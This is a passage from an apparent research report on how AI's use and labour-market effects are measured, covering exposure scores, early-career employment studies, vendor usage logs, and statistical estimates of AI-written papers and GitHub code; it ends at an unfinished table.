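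The researchers chose the 0.05% cut-off because it left the fewest occupations with all or none of their activities covered. This makes occupations easier to compare, but the scores are not percentages of anything. Scores rose over the nine months, mostly because people brought more varied work to the chatbot. The number of goals that made up three quarters of activity grew from 20 to 28.

In March 2026 Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory published a measure that combines the 2023 scores with records of how people use the company's Claude models, taken from the Anthropic Economic Index. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it E1 or E2 and it appears often enough in work-related Claude traffic. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use in which a person works with the model gets half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each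 takes.

In computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical score was 94% and observed exposure was 33%. Part of the difference must be work that AI could do but isn't doing yet. However, observed exposure covers only Claude, so it leaves out a programmer who uses a competitor's model and an accountant whose ledger software runs on one. Collaborative use also gets only half weight, which lowers the figure further.

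The measure also never counts a task as exposed if the 2023 raters marked it E0, however much people use AI for it. Only about 3% of the Claude use that Anthropic observed was for such tasks, but they are among the more interesting ones for anyone looking for new capabilities, because AI turned out to be useful for something the raters had ruled out.

### Agreement on the order, disagreement on the amount

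Most scores rank occupations similarly. Tomlinson and colleagues found an employment-weighted correlation of 0.73 between their scores and the 2023 scores. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between a language-model exposure score and the ability-based index of Felten, Raj and Seamans. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* found a rank correlation of 0.84 between that index and its own task scores, though for only 193 occupations. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three models scored the tasks, and each set of scores correlated with β at 0.91 or 0.92.

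High correlations are weaker evidence than they may seem, since almost any method will rate writers as more exposed than roofers. Mouchel and colleagues ran a harder test. Among tasks that the 2023 scores rate as at least half exposed, they checked whether higher scores predicted which ones people actually used Claude for. When a task with Claude use was paired with one without, the task with Claude use had the higher score 54% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% expected by chance. Across 756 whole occupations, the scores had a correlation of 0.64 with Anthropic's observed exposure, but this is partly because Anthropic's measure uses the 2023 ratings as a filter.

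Scores differ much more on how exposed jobs are. Northwestern's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* describes a test in which four AI models scored the same task descriptions under the same rule. Depending on the model, between 14% and 51% of the average job's tasks could be affected, and between 3% and 51% of occupations were at high risk. In the study by Mouchel and colleagues, the average task score fell from 0.47 to 0.31 when the same seven models received news articles, research abstracts and workplace details, and had to break each task into parts.

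Scores for individual occupations can also change a lot. Between the 2023 scores and one version of the new index, court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. A claim such as "a third of this job is exposed" therefore means little without the scoring rule, the rater and the date. Broad comparisons such as "office work is more exposed than construction" are safe under nearly any method.

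### Young workers in exposed jobs

Economists often use these scores to look for effects on employment. They sort occupations by exposure and check whether the more exposed ones did worse after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The best-known example looks at early-career workers.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly records on 3.5 to 5 million employees from ADP, a large American payroll company. They divided occupations into fifths by β. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of economy-wide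 job losses.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found problems in the same kinds of jobs, but starting earlier. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate unemployment risk in 22 broad occupational groups. Risk in the more exposed groups began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and levelled off afterward. In 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and those gaps also opened before late 2022.

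Both findings could be right. In the payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall returned the gap to about its 2018–2019 level by November 2022, and the remaining 17 came later. One would expect an early deterioration when a boom ends, but the end of the boom doesn't explain why the gap kept growing for more than three years afterwards.

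The two datasets also cover different people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the gap to weaker hiring, with no increase in departures. Someone who never got a first job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so claims data would largely miss the weaker hiring. Frank and colleagues added LinkedIn profiles for that reason, but their data on job starts stops in December 2024, before the gap's latest widening.

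Interest rates are the main rival explanation, and Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists raised it soon after the first version of the payroll study. The Federal Reserve began to raise rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. When Frank and colleagues let the effect of exposure vary with the interest rate, the period after ChatGPT explained almost nothing more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and their estimate barely changed. Neither test is decisive. The first could attribute an effect of AI to interest rates, since both were rising in 2023. For the second, Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their sensitivities come from before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries. The widening after rates peaked counts against interest rates as the only explanation.

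Controlling for education makes more difference. In the payroll study's main regression, employment of young workers fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the estimate to 9 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. It isn't clear whether the graduate control removes a distortion or part of AI's effect. Graduates may have suffered from something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, or AI may be affecting them because it's good at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so the exposure score comes close to just identifying graduate office work.

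The size of the gap also depends on the data. From 2022 to 2024, the payroll records show a gap of 13 points between the most and least exposed fifths, while a large national household survey shows a gap of 2 points, which could be chance. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration.

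Other studies have found mixed results. Anthropic's economists found no clear rise in unemployment in jobs with high observed exposure, but the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started such jobs was 14% lower than in 2022, a barely significant result. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Jobs* (2025) used five exposure measures and, in Goldschlag's summary, found little evidence of a difference in employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' findings favour an AI effect, because the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to assist their own work. Interest rates and remote work don't obviously explain that pattern.

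Hiring of young people into exposed office jobs seems to have fallen, at least in white-collar industries, and some of the fall began before ChatGPT. AI may well have added to it since, but the estimates don't establish how much. Frank and colleagues also question using November 2022 as the starting date, because models were improving before and after it and ChatGPT's release was mainly a jump in public awareness. Embedded AI has an even less clear starting date. When an accountant's software gained a useful assistant depends on the vendor, the licence and sometimes the country, and exposure scores include none of these factors.

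### When the model changes and the score doesn't

Mouchel and colleagues note that researchers are still using the 2023 scores in 2026. In the ADP study, for example, the gap grew from 15% to 19% because employment changed, while each occupation kept the exposure score GPT-4 had given it. Using old scores may do little harm when sorting jobs into broad groups, since the order is fairly stable, but they can't track gains in capability because an occupation's score can't rise until somebody scores it again.

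Task lists also go out of date. If accountants begin to spend an hour a day checking an AI assistant's entries, that work won't count until O*NET lists it, and the drafting it replaced will keep its old weight. Eloundou and colleagues had a more basic doubt about whether a list of tasks can fully describe a job, since some of what makes a person competent may never be listed.

In the accounting firm, β is 35% before the assistant arrives, and it stays at 35% when the assistant saves 2% of the firm's hours and when the stronger model raises the saving to 4%. Rescoring wouldn't necessarily help, because the 2023 rule counts a task as exposed only if the time it takes falls by at least half. The assistant cuts the time on its tasks by 20% at first and by 40% from month 7, so someone who applied the rule to the actual product would label those tasks E0 in both periods. If a third model then cut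 the time by 50%, all of them would become exposed at once, although the firm's saving would only rise from 4% to 5% of its hours.

Mouchel and colleagues designed their index to be updated regularly. Their system collects new articles and research, and rescores a task when the most relevant passages change. This should work for advances that people write about, but an unannounced model change may leave nothing to collect, so the task would keep its old score. A measure like Tomlinson and colleagues' is more likely to detect the change, because a stronger model should complete more of the requests in the logs. But it would require new logs from the product in question, and their study covered a chatbot.

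A new round of scores also usually comes from a newer rater. Four models produced averages from 14% to 51% under one rule, so a rise from 35% to 45% between two years could come entirely from the change of rater. Researchers could isolate the gain by having the same rater score every task twice, using descriptions of the old product and then the new one, but they would have to know that the product had changed.

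## What do software companies' usage records show, and what do they leave out?

Usage records could reflect a product's move to a stronger model, which exposure scores miss, because the product's log gains entries each time someone uses it. But a log covers only the events the vendor chose to record, and different companies hold different parts of the log.

### One suggestion and the records it leaves

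Suppose an accountant at the invented firm starts a letter to a client, and the assistant in her word processor suggests a 50-word paragraph. The vendor's software produces it by sending the unfinished letter to a model. The company that runs the model bills for tokens, the words and fragments of words that the model reads and writes. The vendor can log that the suggestion appeared and that the accountant accepted it. She then rewrites parts of it, and a week later 20 of the 50 words are still in the letter.

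Two ratios summarise many such events:

acceptance rate = suggestions accepted / suggestions shown

retention rate = accepted words still in the document after a set time / words accepted

(Software companies also use "retention" for the share of customers who keep using a product, which is a different thing.) Here are invented figures for a sample of the firm's suggestions just before and after the vendor installs the stronger model:

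| | Month 6 | Month 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 100 |
| Suggestions accepted | 30 | 30 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 30% |
| Words accepted | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Words still there a week later | 600 | 1,200 |
| Retention rate | 40% | 80% |

The acceptance rate could stay at 30% while the amount of work staff keep doubles, if they accept a paragraph after reading its first line and judge the rest later. The rate can also rise when nothing has improved. Suppose staff accept 30 of 100 suggested paragraphs. If the vendor stops showing the 50 weakest and staff accept 20 of the other 50, the rate rises to 40%, but staff have accepted ten fewer paragraphs.

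Whether people keep AI-written text is a closer measure of useful work, though they also keep paragraphs they haven't read and delete good ones because a client changed plans. The measure doesn't apply to a summary that someone reads and closes.

Token counts are a poor guide to value, since a rejected suggestion uses as many tokens as an accepted one. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that work conversations tend to use more tokens when the task belongs to a better-paid occupation, but there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

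### Who can see what

The table below describes a typical assistant in an office suite whose vendor rents a model from another company and runs it in the cloud. Contracts and privacy settings change some of the entries.

| | Model developer | Software vendor | Employer | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | Yes | Yes | If it pays by use | Rarely |
| Product and feature behind the request | Often only the vendor's account | Yes | Usually the application | Yes |
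| Suggestions shown and accepted | No | Yes, if it logs them | Totals, if the vendor reports them | Own use only |
| Text still there a week later | No | Only if it compares versions of the document | Could check its own files | Yes |
| Model that answered | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Purpose of the work | Guesses from the text | Guesses from the text and the feature | Often | Yes |
| Use of a competitor's AI | No | No | In part | Yes |

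Although the developer knows the model best, it knows the least about the work people do with it. Vendors reach the model through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. For the index's January edition, Anthropic (2026) could analyse API traffic only as single requests with their answers, because nothing links a request to earlier ones. If the accountant asks for a letter, then a shorter version, then a warmer tone, the developer may count three separate jobs. It knows that the office-suite vendor is paying, but a request to shorten a paragraph looks much the same whether it came from the word processor or the email program.

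AI agents, which carry out a job in many steps, make this worse. According to the March edition of the index (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, splits work into smaller API calls, which the index labels as distinct tasks. One afternoon of programming can therefore look like a wide range of activities.

The vendor can connect the steps because it built the feature. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced traces, step-by-step records of what an agent did, for companies that build on its models. Employers get summaries, such as the reports described in Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026), which cover what work their staff do with Claude and where, along with surveys to collect feedback on it.

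Microsoft's Copilot Dashboard gives employers a count of active users. An active user is someone who performed at least one intentional action with Copilot in a supported application in the past 28 days (Young, 2026, *Adoption Telemetry*). Microsoft also publishes a finer scale, in which habitual users are people who used Copilot in at least nine of the last 12 weeks, and power users are those who also averaged at least 15 actions a week. A summary that appears above an email thread without a click presumably doesn't count as an intentional action, so someone could benefit from these summaries daily without being counted as an active user. In the accounting firm, the dashboard would show the same 25 active users before and after the stronger model arrived.

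When a model runs on the user's own device, no record of its use exists elsewhere unless the vendor builds its software to report it. The main published datasets come from cloud services, so they miss this use.

### Sorting conversations that nobody reads

Companies that publish usage data rarely let researchers read people's conversations, so they have a model sort them. Anthropic uses a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. A researcher writes a question, such as what kind of guidance a person wants, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. The tool groups the answers, and the researcher sees only the final categories and the percentage of conversations in each. For occupational statistics, Claude also matches conversations to tasks in O*NET, the American job database that exposure scores use.

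A badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch because no one can check the original conversations. Its own staff rework their questions over several weeks. Outside researchers in a pilot programme couldn't do that, so they practised on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude's data does, and some questions that worked on it produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's data.

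To check the measures it introduced in January, Anthropic compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of chats that users had given it permission to read by sending feedback. It tested the API versions of the measures on internal and synthetic data. Neither set is fully representative, and Anthropic describes the measures as "directionally accurate" rather than exact. They are accurate enough to show that programming requests are harder than recipe requests, but small errors matter more for rare activities. If 1% of conversations are about payroll and the model wrongly labels 2% of the others as payroll, the category will appear to make up about 3% of conversations, and about two thirds of those will be misclassified.

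The model that sorts the conversations also changes over time. Between August and November 2025, the share of Claude.ai conversations in which people handed over a whole task fell 4 points to 45%, and the share in which they worked with Claude rose 5 points to 52%. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory, may have encouraged collaboration. But it had also replaced the sorting model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says such replacements usually have modest effects, but even a modest effect could account for a 4-point change.

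Claude rated its own work as successful for 67% of tasks on Claude.ai and 49% of tasks through the API. Part of that gap may come from the method, because a chat record includes the user's later corrections, while an API record stops after one answer.

### What the published data show

The Anthropic Economic Index is the most detailed public series. According to Goldschlag's summary of the first edition (Handa and colleagues, 2025), software development and writing made up about half of use, and 36% of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. By February 2026, that share of occupations was 49%. The share is based on every task seen in any edition, so it can only rise, and it barely moved between November and February.

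The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) was the first edition of the index to include businesses' API traffic. This traffic is the part of the index closest to embedded AI because it comes from software that other companies have built on Claude. For the January edition, Anthropic sampled a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records from one week in November 2025. About 74% of the API records were for work, compared with 46% of the conversations. In three quarters of the API records, the user or program had handed over a whole task.

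Office and administrative tasks rose by 3 points in three months to 13% of API traffic. The categories include some that would suit the accounting firm:

- analysing business emails and drafting replies, 0.28% of records
- building and maintaining systems that process invoices, 0.24%
- sorting emails under set labels, 0.23%

These shares don't measure how much AI is in office software. The sample contains only requests sent directly to Anthropic, so it leaves out products that reach Claude through another company's cloud. It also includes Claude Code, which had grown to a large share of API traffic by February. A rise in programming through the API may therefore reflect the success of Anthropic's own product more than the spread of AI through other companies' software.

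The March edition, which covers a week in February, found that use on Claude.ai had become more varied. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of conversations, down from 24% in November, partly because programmers were moving to Claude Code. Sales outreach and automated trading had each at least doubled their share of API traffic.

For the June edition, Anthropic began sampling conversations continuously and recording what each one produced. In chat and Cowork, its agent for office work, the most common outputs were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). A typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. People gave Claude more freedom in Claude Code even when the same class of model did the work, and Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model here. The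 2025 report gave more weight to the model, but on a different question, what people use it for. It found that chat and the API served fairly similar occupations in many cases, and suggested that this was because the models' capabilities, rather than the products, determine use.

OpenAI's main counterpart is *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji and colleagues (2025), which used automated sorting on conversations from the consumer version of ChatGPT. Writing was the most common work task. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of use, while the number of work messages also grew, but more slowly. Goldschlag reports these percentages as the share of work messages instead. Because the study covers the consumer product, it shows little about the use of OpenAI's models inside other companies' software.

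*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a successor study of a much narrower group, analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a special ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists followed up on about a third of requests, for instance to have the AI check or revise its answer. An acceptance rate would leave out these follow-ups, which take up some of the time that AI saves.

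Microsoft's AI diffusion reports estimate the share of each country's population that uses generative AI. They start from Microsoft's own telemetry and adjust for internet access, population and Microsoft's share of devices. For the second half of 2025, the worldwide estimate was about 16%. The adjustments matter a great deal in countries where most people go online with phones that don't run Microsoft's software. Anthropic notes that its data and Microsoft's both show school use is more common in poorer countries and leisure use in richer ones. This agreement is useful support for the finding because the two companies have different customers.

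### Adoption telemetry

Counts of active users treat someone who tries an assistant twice a week the same as someone whose whole job has changed. In August 2026, Young proposed "adoption telemetry" to tell them apart. It means continuously measuring changes in how people work, using the logs that software already produces and an explicit model of the stages of change. Young sets four requirements:

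- Computable: software works out every classification from the logs, with no expert judgement.
- Model-explicit: the stages and thresholds are public, so that others can dispute them.
- Population-level: results describe teams or other groups, never individuals.
- Intervention-mapped: each problem the method can identify has a stated type of response. For example, if people know about a tool but see no reason to use it, the employer should show how it helps in their particular role.

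Young's own version has five stages, called Notice, Attempt, Navigate, Transform and Embed. Someone who has access to the assistant but hasn't used it is at Notice, and using it in three different weeks brings them to Navigate. To reach Transform, they need six active weeks, 12 or more turns in at least 60% of their sessions, and success in at least 55% of their tasks. Embed also requires them to have been active in 90% of the weeks since they first used the assistant.

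Young tested the method on simulated workforces. In two of them, at least 98% of staff became regular users, so a usage dashboard would have rated them about equally, but the method placed 25% of one workforce in the top two stages and none of the other. This shows the calculation works, but Young points out that the test is circular, because the thresholds and the simulated problems were developed together. Nobody has yet shown that they fit a real company.

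The method also assumes that a person starts each interaction, and Young acknowledges that this fails for agents that run on a schedule or a trigger. If the accounting firm has its assistant match payments to invoices every night, staff will open it less often. The log will show the same decline as if they had given up on it, and a firm following the method would try to get them to use it again.

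Autocomplete, an embedded feature, has no turns, so it can't help anyone reach Transform however much time it saves. A stronger model may even lower people's level, since a blog post that takes 13 turns in chat, enough to pass the 12-turn threshold, takes only one prompt in Claude Code. In other cases a better model would raise their level. If the model increased an accountant's success rate from 50% to 60%, she could move from Navigate to Transform without changing her habits. Her employer might then wrongly credit a training course held that month.

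### Unusual users and selective releases

Critics of company data make two main complaints: the users aren't typical, and the companies decide what to publish.

A software company's users can differ sharply from the workforce as a whole. In spring 2026, Anthropic surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 responses to their sessions. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. The sample excludes people with fewer than five recent sessions, so it somewhat overstates how unusual Claude's users are. Researchers can reweight such data by occupation, but it will still leave out the work people do with a competitor's product.

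Managers were 23% of respondents in the same survey, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. A manager who asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet formula will probably be counted under computing. So the index's occupational figures show which occupations' tasks people bring to Claude, but they aren't a reliable guide to what jobs those people hold.

Companies also tend to publish shares rather than totals, which hides growth. Programming and related tasks fell from 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34% that November. If the total number of conversations doubled in that time, the number involving these tasks would still have risen by 70%.

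The second complaint is harder to test, because outsiders can't see what a company decided not to release, but the choice of topics is suggestive. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published studies of scientists within about two months of each other. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) drew on 207,000 research sessions. Google's *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined data on 15 million Gemini interactions with a survey of over 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week. Science is a worthwhile subject, but it also shows AI at its most admirable. Meanwhile, the public dashboard for the Anthropic Economic Index was still dated June in mid-November. Goldschlag warns that a company can stop publishing whenever it no longer sees a benefit.

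Estimates based on usage records can depend heavily on a company's choice of method. Anthropic used its logs to estimate that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth over a decade, counting only tasks with at least 200 conversations in the sample. Including every task with at least 15, the minimum it allows for privacy, would have raised the estimate to about 5 points. Anthropic chose the higher cut-off because that reproduced an earlier estimate. To its credit, it disclosed all this in a footnote, but the data can't show which cut-off is right. When Anthropic also allowed for tasks that Claude fails, the estimate fell from 1.8 to 1.2 points.

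Usage records are still worth using because no other source is nearly as detailed. The Census Bureau's AI supplement asked firms about 15 business functions, while the January index found more than 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai alone. Logs don't depend on people remembering that they used AI or recognising it. They also capture daily changes that a survey of 3,000 workers could not track. On 14 April 2026, the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions made up eight times as large a share of conversations as on an average day in May.

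Giving outside researchers access would partly answer the second complaint. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three research groups design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. Its contracts limited its review to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and the groups could publish results inconvenient for the company. A Stanford University group found that over half of conversations involved consequential work, whereas earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. Anthropic still chose the partners and removed or altered some categories, affecting less than 5% of each study. It also found the programme slow and expensive, so such arrangements may provide only a few studies a year.

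Another of the groups, the AI evaluation organisation METR, is using the logs to study how gains change from one model to the next. It compares how long coding tasks took with different Claude models to Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. The early results suggest that newer models save considerably more time. The estimates are an obvious weak point, though they correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of software developers. METR can compare models because an AI developer's records show which model handled each session, which survey respondents often don't know. For the accounting firm's letters, only the office-suite vendor could match the model to the surviving text, and it doesn't have to publish the result.

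## Can unreported AI use be detected in text and code?

Researchers can look for signs of AI in published text and code without vendors' logs or disclosure by authors, who may not recognise the AI they use or may prefer not to mention it. But a single document rarely contains enough evidence to show whether AI was used. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, cite studies in which people distinguished AI text from human text barely better than chance, and note that OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because of low accuracy. It is easier to estimate how much of a large collection AI wrote than to identify which documents it wrote.

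### The mixture method

AI models use some words much more often than people do. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human documents and 11% of AI documents, and researchers find it in 3% of a new collection. If a is the share of documents that AI wrote:

share with the word = (1 − a) × human rate + a × AI rate

3% = (1 − a) × 1% + a × 11%

a = (3 − 1) / (11 − 1) = 20%

In a collection of 1,000 documents, this means AI wrote 200, and 22 of them contain the word. People wrote the other 800, and 8 of them contain it. Assuming that AI wrote every document containing the word would miss 178 AI documents and lead to false accusations over 8 human ones, but the estimate for the whole collection would still be right.

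Liang and colleagues applied this method to peer reviews (researchers' assessments of each other's papers) from four AI conferences. They took the human rates from reviews written before ChatGPT. For the AI rates, they had a language model write reviews using papers and the conferences' reviewing instructions. They then counted the adjectives in each sentence. No single value of a fits so many words exactly, so they chose the value that made the observed sentences most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. Before applying it to the conference reviews, they checked it on artificial mixtures with a known AI share.

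The estimates ranged from 6.5% to 16.9% of the text, depending on the conference. They cover only text that AI wrote or substantially changed, not spell-checking or small edits. At one conference, the word "meticulous" had become about 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence. The estimated AI share rose sharply in the last three days before review deadlines, which makes the method more believable because we would expect people to want help then.

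The result depends on both reference rates. If the AI rate in the example were 6% rather than 11%, the same 3% would imply an AI share of 40%. Researchers have to guess the AI rate, because they don't know which models authors used or what prompts they gave. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) reports that two teams using this approach on the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 estimated AI shares of 35% and 18%.

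The human rate can also be wrong, since a word that is rare in one field or country may be ordinary in another. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) tests for this by estimating the AI share of each group of publications twice, once with a human baseline shared by all groups and once with a baseline from the same country and field. It also applies the method to publications from 2021, when the true AI share was practically zero.

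### Words that appear too often

Another method needs no samples of AI text. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea from studies of excess deaths during the Covid pandemic. The team collected 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word. They then extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict each word's share for 2024, and compared the prediction with the actual share.

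"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential", already a common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. During the pandemic, nearly all the words that appeared more often than expected were about the research subject, such as "respiratory". In 2024, nearly all were style words, such as "crucial" and "notably", whose increase no new research topic would explain.

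If AI is the only cause of the 5.2-point excess, AI must have processed at least 5.2% of the abstracts. Each abstract counts once, however often it uses the word, so each surplus abstract is one that AI changed. The true share is probably higher, because the excess doesn't include abstracts that AI processed without adding the word, or AI-processed abstracts that would have contained it anyway.

Counting groups of words gives a higher minimum estimate of AI use than counting single words. Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts with at least one of 291 rare style words and found an excess of 13.6 percentage points, while a separate group of ten common words gave 13.4. They put the minimum for 2024 at 13.5%, or at least 200,000 papers a year. The minimum was about 5% for papers from Britain and 41% for computation papers from China, but they note that native English speakers may be better at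 noticing and deleting unnatural words.

Holzwarth and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, found a way to raise the minimum:

AI share ≥ (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

For example, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained "these" in December 2025, against an expected 33%. The plain excess is 17 points. But only the other 67% of abstracts could show an excess, because the rest would have contained "these" in any case. The minimum is therefore 17 / 67, or 25%. The researchers then used much larger groups of words, so that nearly every AI-assisted text would contain at least one of them. At that point the minimum should be close to the true share, and in simulated data it was within 2 points. They treat these results, from 1.2 million open-access papers, as estimates:

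| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The 89% figure includes any full paper with signs of AI anywhere in it, so it doesn't mean AI wrote 89% of the text. In random 255-word passages from December 2025, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

The weak point is the expected share, which comes from extending a 2018 to 2022 trend line by three years. With large groups of words, a small error in that line changes the estimate a lot. If 98% of papers contain at least one marker word and the expected share is 90%, the estimate is 8 / 10, or 80%. If the correct expected share is 93%, the estimate falls to 5 / 7, or 71%. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026), which analyses 207,111 papers up to August 2026,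 points out that since November 2022 nobody has been able to observe what word frequencies would be without language models.

*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) partially checks the method by running it on abstracts from 2022. Almost all of them predate ChatGPT, so any excess in them is a false alarm. This check doesn't test a forecast three or four years ahead.

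Holzwarth and colleagues cite some support from a survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of respondents used language models for writing help in mid-2025. The comparison is loose because the survey counted people, while the text method counts papers, which usually have several authors. It seems safe to say that most new biomedical papers contained some AI-assisted text by late 2025, but the exact figure of 89% is less certain.

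### AI-written functions on GitHub

The best-known estimate for code uses code from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. For *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions (blocks of code that each do one task) in the programming language Python.

The researchers started with 4,000 human-written functions. Some came from GitHub projects in 2018, before AI coding tools were available, and the rest were solutions from two collections of programming problems. To make AI versions, the researchers had one language model describe what each function did and a second write new code from the description. Both versions in each pair did the same job, so the classifier had to learn differences in style. The AI code came from three OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini.

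The researchers trained the classifier on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest. It scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then corrected for the errors that remained:

AI share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the classifier flags 90% of AI-written functions and 8% of human-written ones (these rates are invented). If it flags 32% of new functions, the estimated AI share is (32 − 8) / (90 − 8), or 29%. This is the same arithmetic as in the one-word example, with "flagged by the classifier" in place of "contains the word", so the estimate will also be wrong if real AI code differs from the training examples.

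The final version, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), appeared in *Science* and covered more than 30 million commits, or saved sets of changes, by 160,097 developers. The Complexity Science Hub, which led the study, reported in *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* that AI's share of new functions in the United States rose from about 5% in 2022 to 29% at the end of 2024. The latest shares for other countries were 24% in France, 23% in Germany, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. The Chinese figure could be too low if programmers there used domestic models with a different style.

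The study also estimated that AI had raised quarterly output, measured in commits, by 3.6%. The researchers compared each programmer's quarters with more and less AI code, adjusting for changes that affected everyone. In data from before 2022, when any AI code the classifier detected was a false positive, they found no significant link between detected AI code and output, although one result was borderline. Only experienced programmers gained, even though beginners used AI for more of their code (37%, compared with 27%).

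The comparison can't rule out that people turn to AI in quarters when they have more work, a problem that randomised trials of coding assistants avoid. Commits are also a crude measure, because a one-line fix counts as much as a new program. Complexity Science Hub estimates that AI adds $23 billion to $38 billion a year to the American economy, which is 3.6% of what employers pay for programming work. The estimate therefore assumes that extra commits in public Python projects represent equally valuable gains in all programming.

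### AI coding since 2024

Much of the growth since then has come from coding agents. They often sign their work, for example as co-author of a commit, so researchers can count signatures instead of guessing from style. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) puts the share of GitHub projects with such traces at 15% to 19% in mid-October 2025. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes and Matricon, 2026), a study of 128,018 projects, estimates 22% to 29%. Agents helped with only a handful of commits in some of these projects and with most commits in others.

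The share of individual commits with AI labels is much lower in some important software. Antipov (2026) reports in *Доля коммитов с участием нейросетей на GitHub выросла в десять раз* that the engineer Andrew Nesbitt searched 5,682 repositories for widely used open-source packages. Explicit AI labels appeared in 0.48% of commits in August 2025 and 5.32% in July 2026. Ten projects accounted for 41% of the labelled commits over the year. Some of the growth may reflect more disclosure, since a commit isn't counted if the programmer used AI but deleted the label.

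Agents are far more common across GitHub as a whole. The company's own figures, in *Octoverse* (2026), are for pull requests, which are proposals to change a project. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that an agent wrote the first draft of 17% of them in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. There were 110 million such requests in September, about six times as many as in March. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, calls this "the default way software gets written", which is too strong for a share below half.

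Those figures also imply that other pull requests increased from about 90 million in March to as many as 165 million in September. Some of the programmers who wrote them presumably also used AI, through autocomplete or a chat window, which normally leave no signature. Agents are therefore easier to count than the older AI features in programmers' editors.

### Where the estimates go wrong

The one-word example shows roughly how large the errors can be. In every row below, the true AI share is 20%, and researchers still assume rates of 1% for people and 11% for AI.

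| What has changed | Documents with the word | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|
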